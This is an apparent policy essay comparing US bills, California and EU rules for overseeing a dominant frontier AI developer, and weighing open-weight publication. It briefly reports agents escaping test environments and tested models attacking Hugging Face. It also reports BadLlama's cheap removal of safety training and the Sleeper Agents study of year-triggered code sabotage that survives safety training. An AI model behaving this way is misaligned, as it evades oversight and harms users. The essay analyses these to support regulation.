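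The largest developers, about five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would each have to hire a government-licensed private inspector. The inspector would monitor the company continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. If the inspector found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its release, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves companies and their inspectors more room to decide what counts as safe.

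Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on private organisations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put into law the Trump administration's existing practice, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls a de facto licensing regime. An executive order of 2 June stated that it created no mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Senators had to ask in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) which officials were making such decisions and under what laws, questions that a permit law would at least settle.

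The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of it in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company sold it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties by acting in ways the developers didn't intend.

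The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a developer's AI improves and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. None of the other proposals directly addresses automated AI research, which is the most likely way for one developer to get far ahead of the others.

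The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law. In Gan's model, three developers racing each other could develop superhuman AI scientists in that time.

Under all three proposals, the regulator would answer to the commerce secretary. The president appoints the secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that in the July text the secretary would also appoint the head of the new office, without a Senate vote. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress takes office in January 2027, so Trahan and Schiff will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

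### What California and the European Union already require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no official can stop a release in advance. New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

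The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

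| Measure | What officials can see | What they can stop or require | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Company reports and a private inspector's findings | Courts can block a release if an attorney general asks | Large developers report catastrophic risks |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Private organisations' test results | No release without approval | The permit applies only at release |
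| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Whatever government evaluators inside the company find | The secretary can block a release; CAISI can limit the pace of progress | The evaluators test them before use |
| SB 53 (in force) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Fines, but no power to block | The state gets summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Documents, and the model itself if the AI Office tests it | Repairs, restrictions or withdrawal from the European market | Mostly outside the law |

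The fourth column matters most for a dominant system. Suppose a company trains a model that greatly speeds up its own research and decides not to sell it. California would receive a summary of the company's own risk assessment. The European rules apply mainly once a company puts a model on the market, so the AI Office might have no authority over this one. A release permit would be irrelevant. Only the SAFE AI Act would require government testing before the company first used the model.

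The coalition that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined in September asked the Senate for this kind of examination before both internal and external deployment. The incidents that summer strengthened its case, because OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Testing before internal use would be much harder to enforce than a permit to sell. The public can see when a company puts a model on sale, but a research team might start using an unfinished model without anyone deciding to "deploy" it. Evaluators who insisted on testing every version would slow down harmless work. If they tested only the important versions, they would depend on the company to identify them.

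### Inspecting the only developer

Inspectors often judge a company by comparing it with others. If one developer's agents escape their test environment ten times as often as another's, the inspectors know that better results are possible and can find out what the safer company does. If one company had a dominant system, inspectors could compare its new models only with its own earlier ones or with much weaker models from other developers.

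The FRONTIER Act's private inspectors would also lose their independence. An inspector dismissed by one of five large developers could hope to work for the others, but if only one developer remained, dismissal would put the inspector out of business. The bill tells the regulator to write rules on conflicts of interest, and an inspector that broke them could lose its licence, but those rules would not give it other customers. To keep inspectors independent, the regulator would have to choose the inspector itself and collect the fee from the company.

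Supporters of private inspectors argue that nobody has yet invented good tests for catastrophic risks, and that several competing firms are more likely to invent them than one government office. This argument is reasonable while inspectors have several developers to serve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. With one developer, there would hardly be a market for private inspectors, so the case for government testing would be stronger.

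A government tester needs enough staff to keep up with every release. The institute points out that a permit requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If it had 30 qualified people and a developer released a model every month, CAISI would have to either approve some models after a superficial check or delay them all.

Under the MONITOR Act's permit requirement, a monopolist would have less reason to fight a delay than a company with competitors, since no one could take its customers in the meantime. But officials would find it harder to refuse a monopolist the permit. Hospitals and tax offices could use another model if five companies sold comparable AI and the government blocked one, but if it blocked the only new model, they would all have to wait and would probably complain to the regulator's superiors. The company could also avoid needing a permit by keeping the model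 to itself and earning money from the model's inventions.

The SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of progress would work better with one domestic developer than with several, because rivals will suspect each other of cheating and may be tempted to cheat first. But the regulator would still have to measure progress, and it would rely on tests that the sole developer's engineers understood best.

Aviation gives some idea of how this can go wrong. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the 737 MAX first, the European Union followed the next day, and the FAA did so a day later. Foreign regulators had less at stake in Boeing's success, and they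 didn't need American permission to close their own airspace.

Having several regulators can therefore provide some of the benefits of having several developers. California, Brussels and Washington could each test the same model and publish different conclusions, and a regulator that missed what the others found would be embarrassed. It therefore matters that none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. But Europe can bar a model only from its own market, so it couldn't stop a developer from using one that stays inside a data centre in Texas.

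### When the regulator and the company need each other

A regulator and the company it inspects can come to depend on each other. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as make it safe. Critics thought promoting it had weakened the commission's commitment to safety, and in 1974 Congress split the commission in two. The Commerce Department would face a similar conflict over AI, because it also helps American companies sell their products abroad.

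Regulators also rely on companies for expertise. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a draft law that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. A company may know better than Congress which rules would work, so it isn't improper for it to suggest some. When there are several developers, though, lawmakers can ask a company's competitors what is wrong with its draft.

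*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing examiners permanently inside AI companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who spend years at one site tend to become friends with the people who work there, so the American nuclear regulator limits how long its inspectors can stay at a plant. An AI regulator with only one company to inspect couldn't move its examiners to another. It might also find few experts who hadn't worked for that company, and it couldn't avoid the others' conflicts of interest by assigning them to different companies.

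The company would depend on the regulator too, so the state would be a single sponsor even if it contributed no money. If the MONITOR Act had been in force during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the president could have pressed the Commerce Department to hold up Anthropic's next permit until the company gave in. Officials could have cited a safety concern, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it was real.

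Congress could reduce this danger by listing the grounds on which the regulator may refuse a permit, requiring written reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Those rules would also slow the regulator down when a model really was dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to let the regulator issue emergency orders that expire after a few weeks unless a judge renews them.

### What publishing weights gives away

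Inspectors and permits can restrain the people in charge of an AI, while publishing its weights gives other people the AI itself. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, neither the company nor a government can take them back. If Fable 5's weights had been published, the order that made Anthropic withdraw the model would have had no effect on people running it on their own computers.

The company also gives up control over how people use that model. Users can retrain it for a rare language, stop it from refusing requests or examine how it works. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one for intelligence work, and Meta could object but had no way to switch the model off.

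A company that publishes a model's weights still has its staff, its training methods and its next model, which are most of what keeps it ahead. It also has no obligation to publish again. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 but withheld those of GPT-3.

A developer that publishes its model's weights also keeps its computers. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each number needs one byte. Running one copy therefore takes at least 13 advanced chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a university could rent. But a developer with a million of these chips can run tens of thousands of copies at once and use them all to develop a better model.

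Publishing the weights of a dominant system would end the developer's monopoly on that version, though it might still have a monopoly on building better ones. MacAskill suggests that a dominant project could give power back this way, but this would work only if other groups had enough computers to run the model and the project published its latest model instead of an old one.

### How far open models trail

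Published weights currently give people access to models that are less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

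How much such a gap matters depends on the user. Suppose the best closed model can complete 80% of a company's programming tasks, and an open one can complete 60% at a tenth of the cost. Many businesses would choose the open model, but someone defending a power grid against attackers who had the closed one might not.

The lag also stays short only if companies keep publishing their models. They do so partly to win customers from closed models, and they can stop when that is no longer profitable. If one developer's AI began to speed up its own research, a three-month gap at today's pace might become a gap of years in capability, even if the publishers kept working as fast as before.

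### Apertus, a public model

A government can pay for an open model so that its publication doesn't depend on a company's business plan. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released one called Apertus. They published the training code and data preparation methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can check how they made it. Few companies that publish weights disclose this much.

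Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. They used as many as 4,096 chips at a time on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the larger model that gives

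6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴.

That is about a sixteenth of California's threshold, and below the European one too.

The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 per cent on six tests of general language understanding, according to its developers' own technical report. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model of the same size released over a year earlier, averaged 67.3 per cent. The leading companies were well ahead of both by the time Apertus came out.

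This is a respectable result for a small country, and Apertus may be very useful to speakers of languages that companies neglect. Public institutions decide its purpose, and anyone can use or inspect it. But it gives Switzerland little protection against a dominant system, because a public model restrains a private monopolist only if customers would accept it as a substitute. To catch up, Switzerland would need far more chips, so it would probably have to share the cost with other countries.

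### Misuse

The most serious objection to open weights is that criminals can download them too. Developers of closed models can watch for suspicious requests and ban users, but they can't do either to someone running the weights on their own computer. Refusals trained into the model are also fairly easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

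One reply is that developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting model resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens. But it could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because repairing software requires understanding how it fails.

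Another reply is that publishing a model also helps defenders. The volunteers who received hundreds of bug reports from Claude Mythos could have used the model to write fixes if Anthropic had published it. But attackers could have used it the same day, and exploiting one flaw takes less time than fixing and updating software everywhere. A developer could instead give defenders the model some months before publishing it. This seems the better policy for models with dangerous skills, provided someone outside the company can check that the delay is for safety and not sales.

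A permit system would have to treat publication more strictly than ordinary sale, because an official can't usefully withdraw approval once the weights are public. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have required powerful models to go through a government testing programme before release, and it expressly covered open-source ones. Such a rule could prevent an irreversible mistake, but it could also protect companies with closed models from their cheapest competitors if the regulator demanded safeguards that only those companies can provide.

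### Chinese models in American companies

Some officials also worry that open weights could make their country dependent on another. Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the US government considered this a security risk, it could bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and pay for American open models to replace them.

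A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers needn't send any data to China, and Beijing can't cut off its access. In that respect, an open Chinese model creates less dependence than a closed American one, whose owner can change the price or withdraw access. Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A user who has the weights can look for such a trigger but can't be sure of finding it.

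That is a good reason to keep models of doubtful origin out of power stations. It also applies to closed models, which are even harder for outsiders to examine. A much wider ban would push American companies towards a few closed developers at home unless good American open models already existed, so Congress would do better to support those models first.

The security argument for withholding American weights from China is fairly weak while Chinese developers publish models only months behind American ones. It would be far stronger for a dominant system, because a rival government with enough chips could use the published weights to start rapidly improving its own AI. A developer that wanted to share its power widely would have to decide whether to include that government.
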